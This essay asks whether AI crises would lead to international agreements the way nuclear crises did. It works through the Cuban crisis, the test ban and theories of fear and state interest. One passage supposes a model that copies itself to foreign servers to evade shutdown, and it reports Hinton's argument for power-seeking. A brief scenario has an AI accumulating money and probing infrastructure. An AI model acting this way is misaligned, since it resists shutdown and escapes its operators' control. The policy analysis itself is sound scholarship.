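# Why nuclear crises produced agreements and whether AI crises would work the same way

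## Nuclear crises, the agreements that followed, and what an AI crisis might be

Since the late 1940s, governments with nuclear weapons have several times threatened a rival with them, or feared that the rival was about to use its own. In some cases, the two sides reached an agreement within months. The best-known case is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building missile bases in Cuba. Within ten months, the two countries had set up a "hotline" between their leaders and joined Britain in signing the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Agreement did not always follow so quickly. India and Pakistan fought over the Kargil heights in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, but agreed on no new nuclear measure until 2004.

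The difference matters for artificial intelligence because some people who worry about AI expect governments to act only after a scare. People in AI safety call such a scare a "warning shot" if it stops short of catastrophe and could move people to act. The Cuban missile crisis is the hopeful precedent, but how much hope it justifies depends on why agreements followed that crisis and not others, and on whether an AI crisis would resemble it in the ways that mattered.

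### What counts as a crisis, and as an agreement

A nuclear crisis here means a confrontation in which at least one side with nuclear weapons threatened to use them, put them on alert, or feared their use. Scholars often define the term differently. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, Bell and Macdonald (2019) require two nuclear-armed states and a jump in hostility that makes fighting more likely, but not a nuclear threat. Their definition excludes the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, because the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949. It includes the 2017 standoff between India and China at Doklam, although they think that standoff carried little nuclear risk.

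Bell and Macdonald also argue that nuclear crises differ in kind, depending on whether either side stood to gain by using nuclear weapons first and how well the leaders could control escalation. In their reading, the danger in Cuba was that Kennedy and Khrushchev would lose control of events, while at Kargil the leaders kept control and the danger was that one of them might deliberately use nuclear weapons. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, replying in *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019), accept that there are different kinds of crisis but propose another way of coding them. Any count of crises and the agreements that followed therefore depends a good deal on whose coding is used.

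An arms control agreement is a commitment between rivals that limits weapons or lowers the risk of their use. This broad definition includes measures that many specialists classify separately. For example, the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) treats hotlines and notification rules as "confidence-building measures", which complement formal arms control but cannot replace it. If only limits on numbers of weapons counted, the first US–Soviet agreement after the Cuban missile crisis would be SALT I, in May 1972, nearly ten years later.

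These agreements can be divided into three kinds. Some improve communication, such as the 1963 hotline and the 2005 agreement by India and Pakistan to give each other at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests. Others restrict an activity, as the test ban does. The third kind limits the number of weapons. New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers.

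These kinds of agreement differ in how much verification they need, that is, how much each party has to check that the others are complying. A hotline needs hardly any. A ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere can be checked from outside a country, because instruments there can detect the explosions. Counting another country's warheads is much harder. According to the Arms Control Association's summary of the US–Russian treaties, New START used on-site inspections, regular exchanges of data, notifications, and satellites that neither side would interfere with.

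Governments sometimes sign agreements without any of this. India and Pakistan promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of them every year since January 1992. Each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete, according to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, and the agreement contains no compliance measures. Communication agreements have a different weakness, since governments don't have to use the channels they set up. When India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, the Indian foreign secretary did not use the hotline meant for such misunderstandings, according to the Stimson Center.

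### The record from 1948 to 2026

*U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*, by Masters and Baumgartner, gives a timeline of nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. The list below adds the 1969 confrontation between the Soviet Union and China, and the main crises and agreements between India and Pakistan.

| Date | Parties | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
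| June 1948 – May 1949 | US, Soviet Union | Soviet blockade of West Berlin | Crisis |
| 1958–1961 | US, Soviet Union | Soviet ultimatums over Berlin; US and Soviet tanks face each other in October 1961 | Crisis |
| October 1962 | US, Soviet Union | Cuban Missile Crisis | Crisis |
| June 1963 | US, Soviet Union | Hotline agreement | Communication |
| August 1963 | US, Soviet Union, UK | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Activity |
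| July 1968 | US, Soviet Union, UK and others | Non-Proliferation Treaty, against the spread of nuclear weapons | Activity |
| March – October 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Border clashes, then Soviet hints of a nuclear strike | Crisis |
| September 1971 | US, Soviet Union | Agreement to notify each other of nuclear accidents | Communication |
| May 1972 | US, Soviet Union | SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Numbers |
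| October 1973 | US, Soviet Union | US nuclear alert during the Arab–Israeli war | Crisis |
| June 1979 | US, Soviet Union | SALT II (never in force) | Numbers |
| November 1983 | NATO, Soviet Union | Able Archer, a NATO exercise that Soviet officials may have taken for cover for an attack | Crisis |
| 1986–1987 | India, Pakistan | Brasstacks, a very large Indian military exercise | Crisis |
| December 1987 | US, Soviet Union | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (US withdrew in 2019) | Numbers |
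| December 1988 | India, Pakistan | Agreement not to attack nuclear facilities | Activity |
| July 1991 | US, Soviet Union | START I | Numbers |
| January 1993 | US, Russia | START II (never in force) | Numbers |
| February 1999 | India, Pakistan | Lahore memorandum on reducing nuclear risk | Communication |
| May – July 1999 | India, Pakistan | Kargil War | Crisis |
| December 2001 – October 2002 | India, Pakistan | Military standoff after an attack on India's parliament | Crisis |
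| May 2002 | US, Russia | Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | Numbers |
| 2004–2007 | India, Pakistan | Hotline (2004), notice of missile tests (2005), notice of nuclear accidents (2007) | Communication |
| April 2010 | US, Russia | New START | Numbers |
| February 2019 | India, Pakistan | Air strikes after a bombing in Kashmir | Crisis |
| From February 2022 | Russia, US and allies | Russian nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine | Crisis |
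| May 2025 | India, Pakistan | Four days of fighting | Crisis |
| February 2026 | US, Russia | New START expires | Expiry |

The order of events is not enough to show that the agreements in the last column resulted from the crises above them. A signing date doesn't show when talks began, and the test-ban talks were already several years old when the Cuban crisis broke out. An agreement can also come before a crisis, as when India and Pakistan signed the Lahore memorandum about three months before they were fighting at Kargil. And a signed agreement may have little effect. The 2002 treaty between the United States and Russia had no verification rules of its own, and its warhead limit took effect and expired on the same day, 31 December 2012.

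New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while the two discussed a successor. That period would have ended in August. In December, Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there were still no negotiations and that President Trump had turned down President Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's central limits.

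The closest thing to a successor came on 19 November, when Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a "declaration toward peace" that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. It set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to the Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three leaders also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on in 1985 and that the same three countries, with Britain and France, repeated in 2022. Kimball calls the result useful but far short of what is needed. That seems fair, and by the definition above a promise to talk is not yet an arms control agreement.

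### What an AI crisis might be

Governments made the first nuclear weapons and have kept control of them ever since, but private companies build most AI. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, points out that the US military, which often led technological change during the Cold War, now relies far more on civilian innovation. Frontier developers are the companies and institutes that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. Some developers, including DeepSeek in China, publish their models' parameters, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the hardware can then run these open-weight models, and no one can recall them. Nuclear history has no close equivalent, because a state can give away a bomb design without giving away the plutonium to build it.

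An AI shock is a sudden event involving AI that makes governments fear something much worse. The definition doesn't depend on the amount of damage, so a shock might kill nobody, and an AI system might do a great deal of slow harm without ever causing one. People who discuss AI shocks have at least five different events in mind.

One possible AI crisis is an accident. Cohen, in *The First International Crisis of Artificial Intelligence*, draws a parallel with the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs helped wipe about a trillion dollars off share prices in minutes, faster than people could step in. In a similar AI accident, systems from several firms might react to one another until a payment network or a power grid fails.

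An AI crisis could also come from misuse by criminals or by a state. For example, a gang could use an open-weight model to find flaws in hospital software and shut down hundreds of hospitals in one night. The nearest precedent Cohen gives is Stuxnet, the malicious program that disrupted uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and, in her view, drastically changed how people saw cyberspace.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. For example, a model might copy itself from its developer's computers to rented servers abroad and keep running after staff have tried to shut it down. McNamara reports an argument from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, for why a system might do this: almost any task is easier with more power, so a system that sets its own intermediate goals has a reason to seek power whatever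 its final task is.

A leap in capability by one side could cause a crisis even without a malfunction or malicious intent. If an American developer announced a model that could break into most military networks, China would have cause for alarm even if the model had never attacked anyone. Something similar happened in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a modified version of a missile thought able to reach the United States. According to Masters and Baumgartner, the speed of Soviet progress startled American leaders and raised the prospect of a first strike.

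The remaining possibility is an AI error during a military crisis. Cohen's example comes from a scenario by the researcher Nathan Leys, which reverses a 2015 incident in which Turkey shot down a Russian aircraft. In the scenario, an autonomous Russian air-defence system near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish plane. Russia says the system may have malfunctioned, outsiders can't tell whether it did, and Turkey demands American military action under the North Atlantic Treaty. Of the five events, this one looks most like a nuclear crisis because armed states are already facing each other when it happens. A gang's attack on a hospital seems the least similar, since it may not set governments against each other.

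In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a communication line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. This is the closest thing so far to an AI shock followed by an agreement.

### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

Comparing AI with nuclear weapons has become common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, found by searching academic databases, preprints and policy reports. The works fall into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

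These works acknowledge the objections to the comparison: AI is software and therefore hard to see, it changes very fast, private firms dominate it, and there is no agreement about its danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz's main finding is that most uses of the comparison survive these objections because they don't depend on the two technologies being alike. Some works borrow concepts. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction: each power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals could sabotage the infrastructure behind it. Others draw warnings from nuclear history. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and one study that Hatz reviews attributes the rejection to the impression that the plan would lock in an American lead. Still others cite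 the boldness of the early nuclear proposals to argue that equally bold ones for AI deserve consideration.

This account of what the comparison is good for is persuasive, but Hatz included only works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history and engaged with it in some depth. A writer who looked briefly, judged the comparison useless and moved on would not be among the 43. The review can show how people who like the analogy use it, but not how often it leads them to a correct prediction.

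The Cuban precedent has to support the prediction that an AI crisis would lead to agreements because the Cuban crisis did. That is a causal claim, and it depends on the two cases being alike in the respects that produced the agreements. None of Hatz's four areas is about crises as causes of agreements, although two of the works she reviews come close. Zaidi and Dafoe find that between 1944 and 1951 the shock of the bomb led people to seriously consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive, but that the proposals still failed. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb.

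There are three proposed explanations for why agreements followed some nuclear crises and not others. The first is that leaders who had come close to nuclear war together were frightened enough to accept restraints they had previously refused. The second, more sceptical explanation is that governments signed what already served their interests, such as saving money or keeping the bomb from other countries, and would probably have signed something similar without the crisis. The third is that a crisis produces an agreement only where the conditions for one already exist, including a worked-out proposal, a way to check compliance and leaders who can make their own side comply.

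## The view that shared fear produces agreement

The American foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft (2022) gave a typical version of the fear explanation. In its account, the Cuban missile crisis left both Kennedy and Khrushchev "badly shaken", and in June 1963 Kennedy publicly called for a test ban. The crisis is the easiest case for examining this idea because the two leaders wrote to each other throughout it and most of their letters are now public.

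### From the missile crisis to the test ban

Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" of Cuba on 22 October 1962. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (2022), Kennedy told his brother Robert during the crisis that he thought the chance of nuclear war was between one in three and even.

Khrushchev was alarmed too. *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018) uses Soviet archives to follow him through the week. When he heard about the quarantine, he ordered the Soviet commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without Moscow's permission. On 25 October he told the Presidium, the inner circle of the Soviet leadership, "It is not to our benefit to fight." Later that day he decided to offer to remove the missiles.

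Khrushchev's letter to President Kennedy of 26 October 1962 is long and emotional. He wrote that he had been through two wars and knew that a war stops only after it has "rolled through cities and villages". He compared the crisis to a knotted rope that would tighten the harder the two men pulled on its ends, until someone had to cut it. He warned that if people were not wise, they would clash "like blind moles, and then reciprocal extermination will begin". He proposed that Soviet ships carry no weapons to Cuba and that the United States promise not to invade the island, after which Soviet military specialists would have no reason to stay there.

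The next day Khrushchev added a demand that the United States take its Jupiter missiles out of Turkey. The same day a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. That night Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the military wanted the president to "respond to fire with fire", according to Dobrynin's cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry. The president accepted the demand about Turkey on condition that the concession stayed secret. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba, and he had Moscow radio broadcast his letter because he feared the usual delays might start a war.

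The two leaders brought up arms control in the same letters that ended the crisis. Khrushchev wrote on 28 October that he wanted to continue discussing a ban on nuclear weapons and general disarmament. Kennedy replied the same day that "as we step back from danger, we can together make real progress", and named a test ban as a priority. The US State Department's Office of the Historian quotes both messages in an *Editorial Note*. This is about as direct as evidence for the fear view could be. It isn't conclusive, because Kennedy had already told Khrushchev earlier that month that testing was the issue on which they were nearest to agreement.

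On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that with Cuba settled they could now "solve a far simpler question", the ending of nuclear tests. But they disagreed over inspections. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered two or three visits a year because he believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four might be enough. Kennedy replied on 28 December that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Khrushchev answered on 7 January that he thought inspections unnecessary anyway and had already made "a serious step in your direction".

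His offer was less of a breakthrough than it looks. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents with a history of the negotiations, note that three inspections had been the usual Soviet figure until Moscow withdrew it in late 1961. After the crisis, Khrushchev returned roughly to that position. The Americans did move, from about twenty inspections to seven. On 15 April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, jointly wrote to Khrushchev that the difference between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve", but also that "we have reached an impasse", and offered to send senior envoys to Moscow. That same month Khrushchev hinted that he might withdraw even the three, according to a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (1963).

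Six months after the crisis, the two sides had exchanged many letters but had no agreement. Burr and Montford credit the end of the deadlock to secret messages among the three leaders and to a speech that Kennedy gave at American University on 10 June. He called for lower tensions and a new effort on the test ban, and announced that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere without waiting for a treaty. Drawing a lesson from Cuba, he said that nuclear powers must avoid confrontations that leave an adversary "a choice of either a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war". Khrushchev called it the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt".

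On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the memorandum that set up the hotline. Talks on the test ban opened in Moscow on 15 July, with W. Averell Harriman representing the United States and Lord Hailsham Britain. The negotiators avoided the inspection problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. The United States had suggested such a treaty in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev had rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, 281 days after Khrushchev's radio message.

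### How fear could lead to an agreement

The explanation starts with leaders who come close to disaster and know it. Knowing in the abstract that nuclear war would be terrible doesn't seem to be enough. Craig and Radchenko describe how Khrushchev read a physicist's report on nuclear weapons in 1954 and, by his own account, could not sleep for several days. Two years later he told his party that modern weapons made war unthinkable, yet he still went on to send missiles to Cuba.

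After a near miss, leaders revise their estimate of the risk. Allison argues that Kennedy had to consider future crises as well as the one he had survived. If each carries a one-in-three chance of war, the chance of getting through two without war is four in nine, and the chance of getting through five is about 13 percent. Nobody can check Kennedy's one-in-three estimate, but the argument also works with a much smaller one. At one in twenty per crisis, ten crises would still carry a 40 percent chance of war. A leader who accepts this reasoning should be willing to give something up to have fewer crises, even if he is pleased with how the last one ended.

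Next, each leader learns that the other is also afraid. This matters because concessions look foolish if the rival is reckless enough to exploit them. Khrushchev told Kennedy on 26 October that he could see the president was "not devoid of a sense of anxiety for the fate of the world". In December Kennedy suggested that perhaps only the people in charge of nuclear weapons "fully realize the awful devastation their use would bring". He was counting his main adversary among the few people who understood his position. Their fear did not make them trust each other, though. Khrushchev still complained to the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favoured inspections were trying to "introduce spies into USSR".

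Finally, the crisis is supposed to give leaders more room at home to compromise. Burr and Montford report that it renewed public concern about nuclear war, which should have made compromise easier. But this step has the weakest support in the 1963 record. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, were still arguing that the country had to test weapons "in all environments" to stay ahead. Their opposition could have led the Senate to reject a treaty. They came to support one after the White House accepted conditions on continued testing and better monitoring. Kennedy had to bargain with the Chiefs months after a crisis in which he had thought nuclear war might be as likely as not.

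The hotline fits this explanation better than the test ban does, because it was a remedy for slow communication, one of the dangers of the crisis. Messages between the leaders took eleven hours during the crisis, according to Allison. Dobrynin later recalled that his embassy gave its cables to a telegraph messenger and could only pray that he would not stop on the way to chat with a girl, as Ruhl (2024) retells in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*.

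The test ban would have done little to prevent another Cuban missile crisis, so linking it to the crisis means assuming that frightened leaders wanted some agreement and took the nearest one available. Some evidence supports this. Kennedy and Macmillan argued in their April letter that the "mere fact" of agreeing on one question would create confidence and make other settlements easier.

### Cohen's theory of nuclear fear

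The political scientist Michael D. Cohen (not the Cohen cited earlier on AI crises) turned this kind of reasoning into a theory. His book *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017) tries to explain why new nuclear powers often behave dangerously for a few years and then calm down.

Cohen argues that leaders learn from their own experience and very little from anyone else's. At first, they judge nuclear threats by the examples that come most easily to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Khrushchev's son Sergei recalled his father learning that the "mere mention" of nuclear missiles had a powerful effect. A leader who believes this keeps making threats until he ends up in a crisis that terrifies him. Afterwards he avoids anything that might lead to another. By Cohen's strict definition, a leader feels fear only when he expects massive destruction within hours or days.

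In *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (2015), Cohen cites laboratory psychology experiments in which people who had seen frightening images, such as snakes or the September 11 attacks, took fewer risks in later choices. Cohen notes that fear hardly changes people's behaviour if they think they have no control over the thing they fear.

Cohen studies two countries in depth. One is the Soviet Union, which by his dating could reliably hit the United States with missiles from 1959. Khrushchev spent the next three years making threats over Berlin and elsewhere, until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. "We started out and then got afraid," he told the Presidium, and that December he said, "Of course I was scared." Cohen argues that this fear led Khrushchev to accept the situation in West Berlin, which he had called intolerable, and to make concessions in the test-ban talks.

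The other main case is Pakistan, which Cohen counts as a nuclear power from 1990. Deaths in the Kashmir conflict rose from 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 in 2001. In May 2002, with India threatening to invade, President Pervez Musharraf "hardly slept" and feared that nuclear war was about to start. In the following years he authorised secret talks with India on Kashmir, and by 2012 deaths had fallen almost to their pre-1990 level.

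One of the book's shorter cases is Mao Zedong, who came to fear a Soviet nuclear attack after Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet force on the disputed border in March 1969. China dug tunnels and moved its leaders out of Beijing. That October, Mao worried that a plane due to bring Soviet negotiators to the capital might be part of an ambush. The two countries later agreed on measures to prevent further clashes. The book also covers Kennedy, Richard Nixon and the Indian prime minister Atal Vajpayee.

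Cohen tests his theory against two others, which Kang summarises in a review of *When Proliferation Causes Peace*. In the first, based on the work of Kenneth Waltz, leaders learn caution from the history of earlier nuclear powers, so new nuclear powers should not go through a dangerous phase. In the second, leaders make threats to show resolve, then back down once the opponent sends a costly signal of its own resolve. This can explain the threats, but Cohen finds that leaders kept making them after receiving such signals.

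The theory explains restraint better than it explains agreement. It requires only one frightened leader, usually the one who started the crisis, and that leader can stop alone, but an agreement requires both sides. The claim that shared fear produces agreements therefore goes further than Cohen's model, although the rivals did end up talking in all three cases above.

Fear is also difficult to measure, as Cohen admits. He relies on leaders' words, military preparations and, in Pakistan's case, partly on newspaper coverage. The newspapers gave the crisis about eight times as much coverage in the last week of May 2002 as they had given the attack on India's parliament in December 2001. Kang objects that the book never explains how an opponent's actions produce the fear, and that it generalises from very few countries. The United States was also pressing Musharraf to stop supporting militants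 at the time, which offers a rival explanation for his behaviour. Cohen replies that Musharraf made no meaningful concessions to that pressure, but acknowledges that its influence is difficult to separate from that of fear.

Berlin is a harder problem for this view. Cohen argues that Khrushchev did not fear imminent nuclear war in either Berlin crisis. Craig and Radchenko argue instead that in 1961 he set out to scare the Americans and "very much ended up scaring himself". If so, fear didn't restrain him for long. Within months he had tested a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever exploded, and the next year he put missiles in Cuba. Cohen could reply that Khrushchev was only worried in 1961 but was terrified in 1962. That may be true, but it needs evidence from the time. Otherwise, defenders of the theory could always call a crisis frightening if restraint followed it and not frightening if it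 didn't.

### What follows for AI

Some AI researchers explicitly predict that shared fear would lead to cooperation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider the possible effects of an AI-enabled terrorist attack, a near miss, or experiments that gave clear evidence of severe danger. They cite the responses to the Cuban missile crisis and the September 11 attacks as signs that threats on this scale can bring "deep and relatively quick international cooperation", even between rivals. They add that states might still refuse to cooperate unless they could verify each other's compliance. Both examples are shocks that were followed by cooperation, so they show that such a response is possible but provide little evidence of how likely it is.

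Other writers want governments to reach agreements without going through a crisis first. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argue that the United States and the Soviet Union found "islands of shared interests" as each came to accept that it could not survive a war with the other. They note that by 1962, American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike.

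Kissinger and Allison don't think AI will repeat this history. Besides the usual objections that private firms develop AI and that software is hard to see, they argue that AI is advancing too fast for negotiations that last decades, so they want restraints in place before countries build AI into their security systems. They dismiss proposals for a global pause or a world regulator because no great power has ever given up a technology it feared a rival would use against it. They suggest starting smaller, with a private conversation between the American and Chinese presidents about the risks each sees, supported by an advisory group of scientists from both countries.

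They proposed a meeting around the Asia-Pacific summit of November 2023, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed there to hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva the following May. Shortly afterwards Christian Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, argued for a US–China hotline for AI incidents, modelled on the 1963 hotline and the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on reporting nuclear accidents. He wrote that the two countries must not wait for AI's version of the Cuban missile crisis.

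Ruhl gives two examples of when the United States and China might need the hotline. In one, an American autonomous weapon malfunctions in the South China Sea and the US military wants China to know that its behaviour is unintended. In the other, China learns that an AI system in a third country has begun accumulating money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two governments have minutes to respond. He also wants each country to notify the other of large AI training runs. His main worry is that China has ignored existing hotlines during crises, including the 2023 crisis over its spy balloon. He sees this as a reason to build the habit of using them, as he thinks Washington and Moscow did because of the missile crisis.

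These proposals conflict with Cohen's theory. Kissinger, Allison and Ruhl want leaders to learn from a crisis that other people went through sixty years ago, but Cohen thinks that no amount of reading history has the effect of being at the brink. If he is right, leaders who have not been frightened by AI will probably accept only measures that require them to give up little. A hotline may well be such a measure, and the United States and China agreed on one for AI in September 2026. Leaders would probably not accept limits on what either country may build, because those would require them to give up more.

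Cohen's theory also suggests that some AI shocks would be more likely to produce agreement than others. In October 1962 Khrushchev could see that his own decisions affected whether there would be a war, and he had days to make them. An AI error during a military standoff might feel similar. But if an AI system had escaped and neither government knew how to stop it, leaders might feel they had no control, and then fear should change their behaviour much less. Some AI accidents might also be over before a president heard of them, and learning afterwards that a disaster nearly happened is probably less frightening than waiting for it.

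### How long the fear lasts

A common objection is that fear fades and leaders then go back to competing. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former head of intelligence at the US Department of Energy, told NTI (2022) that the "palpable fear" of 1962 "has faded over time" and that people have grown complacent.

The reply is that a short window is enough if leaders use it. Mowatt-Larssen himself says that the two sides "lost no time" after Cuba, and he lists the hotline, the test ban and further agreements up to 1972. An agreement can also outlast the fear that produced it. A hotline still works after the people who wanted it have stopped worrying, and governments may prefer not to make the decision to abandon a treaty.

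The 1963 agreements support this reply, but only narrowly. Kennedy died in November 1963, so he and Khrushchev had less than thirteen months in office together after the crisis, and the test ban took more than nine of them. If the spring deadlock had lasted until winter, the two leaders who had gone through the crisis would not have signed any agreement.

The later agreements on Mowatt-Larssen's list are harder to attribute to fear. Cohen expects successors to behave like the leaders they replace, because they probably went through the same fright. This is plausible for Leonid Brezhnev, who was in the Soviet leadership in 1962 and joined Khrushchev in a New Year message to Kennedy about preventing new crises. It is less plausible for Nixon, who was out of office during the missile crisis and signed SALT I with Brezhnev ten years later.

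A nine-month window might be less useful for AI than it was in 1963. Test explosions changed little between October 1962 and August 1963, whereas AI systems could change before negotiators finished an agreement on them. The negotiators in Moscow also started with a proposal that the United States had first made four years earlier, and they needed only a few weeks to turn it into a treaty.

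## The view that state interests produced the agreements

In 1959 the United States first offered a test ban that left out underground tests, and Khrushchev could have accepted it then instead of in 1963. People who doubt that fear produced the agreements point to facts like this. They think a government signs an arms control agreement when it expects to benefit, whether or not it has recently been frightened by a crisis. They therefore need to explain what the treaty offered Washington and Moscow by the summer of 1963. Much of the answer concerns West Germany and China, which took no part in the talks.

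### Germany and China

The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* that both superpowers could live with the division of Europe, and that the Cold War was so dangerous because of Germany, above all the question of whether West Germany would get nuclear weapons. He argues that a fairly stable peace took shape only when the powers had settled that question, and that the test ban was part of the settlement. Under its terms, which no single document contained, West Germany would do without nuclear weapons, American troops would stay there to defend it, and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone.

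In the early 1960s, it was still unsettled whether West Germany would get nuclear weapons. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had promised in 1954 not to develop them on West German territory, as a condition of joining NATO and rearming, but the promise did not cover development elsewhere, according to *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024). Washington was also promoting the Multilateral Force, a NATO nuclear fleet with mixed-nationality crews, which would have given the West Germans a limited say over nuclear weapons. A test ban made a purely German bomb less likely, since all four existing nuclear powers had tested their first bombs above ground. The West German government thought the Moscow talks were about Germany. According to Time's *Cold War* report, it was upset because a test ban combined with a non-aggression agreement might raise East Germany's standing.

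The problem with this account is that the 1963 settlement left a lot unsettled. The plan for a Multilateral Force outlasted the test ban, and CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) dates the understanding between the United States and the Soviet Union on NATO's nuclear arrangements to 1964–1966. Trachtenberg could reply that the direction was clear by 1963. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than saying the issues were settled by then.

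Both superpowers also wanted to hinder China's efforts to build a bomb. During the Moscow talks, Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest. The treaty itself put milder pressure on China, which could either give up the easiest way of testing or defy an agreement that most of the world was joining. *Assaying the Test Ban*, an article from the time, reported that the Chinese accused Khrushchev of conniving with imperialists. China tested a bomb in the atmosphere fourteen months after the signing.

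The treaty failed to stop China, but the Soviet quarrel with China may help explain why Khrushchev signed when he did. A Chinese delegation was in Moscow in July 1963, trying to repair the alliance. On 14 July, the day before the test-ban talks opened, the Soviet Communist Party published an open letter attacking the Chinese leaders. Khrushchev no longer had much Chinese goodwill to lose by signing with the Americans. But the missile crisis had made the quarrel worse, because the Chinese had publicly mocked his retreat from Cuba, so it is hard to separate the effect of the crisis from that of state interests.

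### What each side gained from a partial ban

The ban dealt with radioactive fallout, which had alarmed people around the world, but let weapons laboratories keep testing underground. According to the National Security Archive (2003), pressure for testing on both sides had ended the earlier moratorium and also shaped the treaty. The Archive also writes that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

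American officials hoped the 1963 test ban treaty would preserve a military advantage as well as reduce fallout. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told senators that August that the United States had more experience of underground testing, so confining Soviet tests underground would prolong the American lead. The Soviet government got a treaty that required no foreign inspectors. Neither side gave up much that it urgently needed, since more nuclear tests had taken place in 1962 than in any other year.

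McNamara's argument is an example of "arms control for advantage", the political scientist John D. Maurer's term in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) for a government using an agreement to restrain its rival more than itself. It isn't obvious why the rival would sign. Maurer suggests that one side may be fooled, or that a politically weak leader may need a success at home. The two sides may also gain different things. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave the United States a ten-to-six advantage over Japan in battleships, but an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific left Japan stronger in its own region. Or each side may expect future developments to favour it.

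Maurer's main case is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. In 1969 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard wanted twelve defensive sites, because they thought American electronics would produce a far better system than the Soviet one. The Senate approved the first phase, two sites, only because the vice president broke a tie. Laird and Packard then began to support a strict treaty, since it would limit the Soviet Union to whatever Congress let the Pentagon build. When Congress seemed likely to allow more, they wanted four American sites for every Soviet one. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that Moscow would accept only equality, and the treaty allowed each country two sites. Even so, Laird and his allies kept provisions allowing research, some testing and withdrawal.

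In *The Revolution That Failed*, Brendan Rittenhouse Green finds the same kind of calculation throughout American policy from 1969 to 1979. According to Scott Sagan in the *Book Review Roundtable* introduced by Mahnken, Green argues that American leaders feared the Soviet command economy would win a race in numbers. They therefore negotiated limits on numbers but left themselves free to improve cruise missiles and missiles with several separately aimed warheads, where they were ahead. Green describes the negotiations as wildly popular but without substance.

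Sagan accepts much of this but thinks Green overstates how much civilian leaders controlled nuclear policy. In one case, military planners defined "city" so that a strike would have destroyed Soviet cities even if the president had ordered them spared. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, objects that Green attacks a straw-man version of the theory that nuclear weapons make such competition pointless. That objection barely weakens the point about negotiations, which rests on declassified American documents. Maurer admits, however, that the evidence on Soviet motives is limited and mixed.

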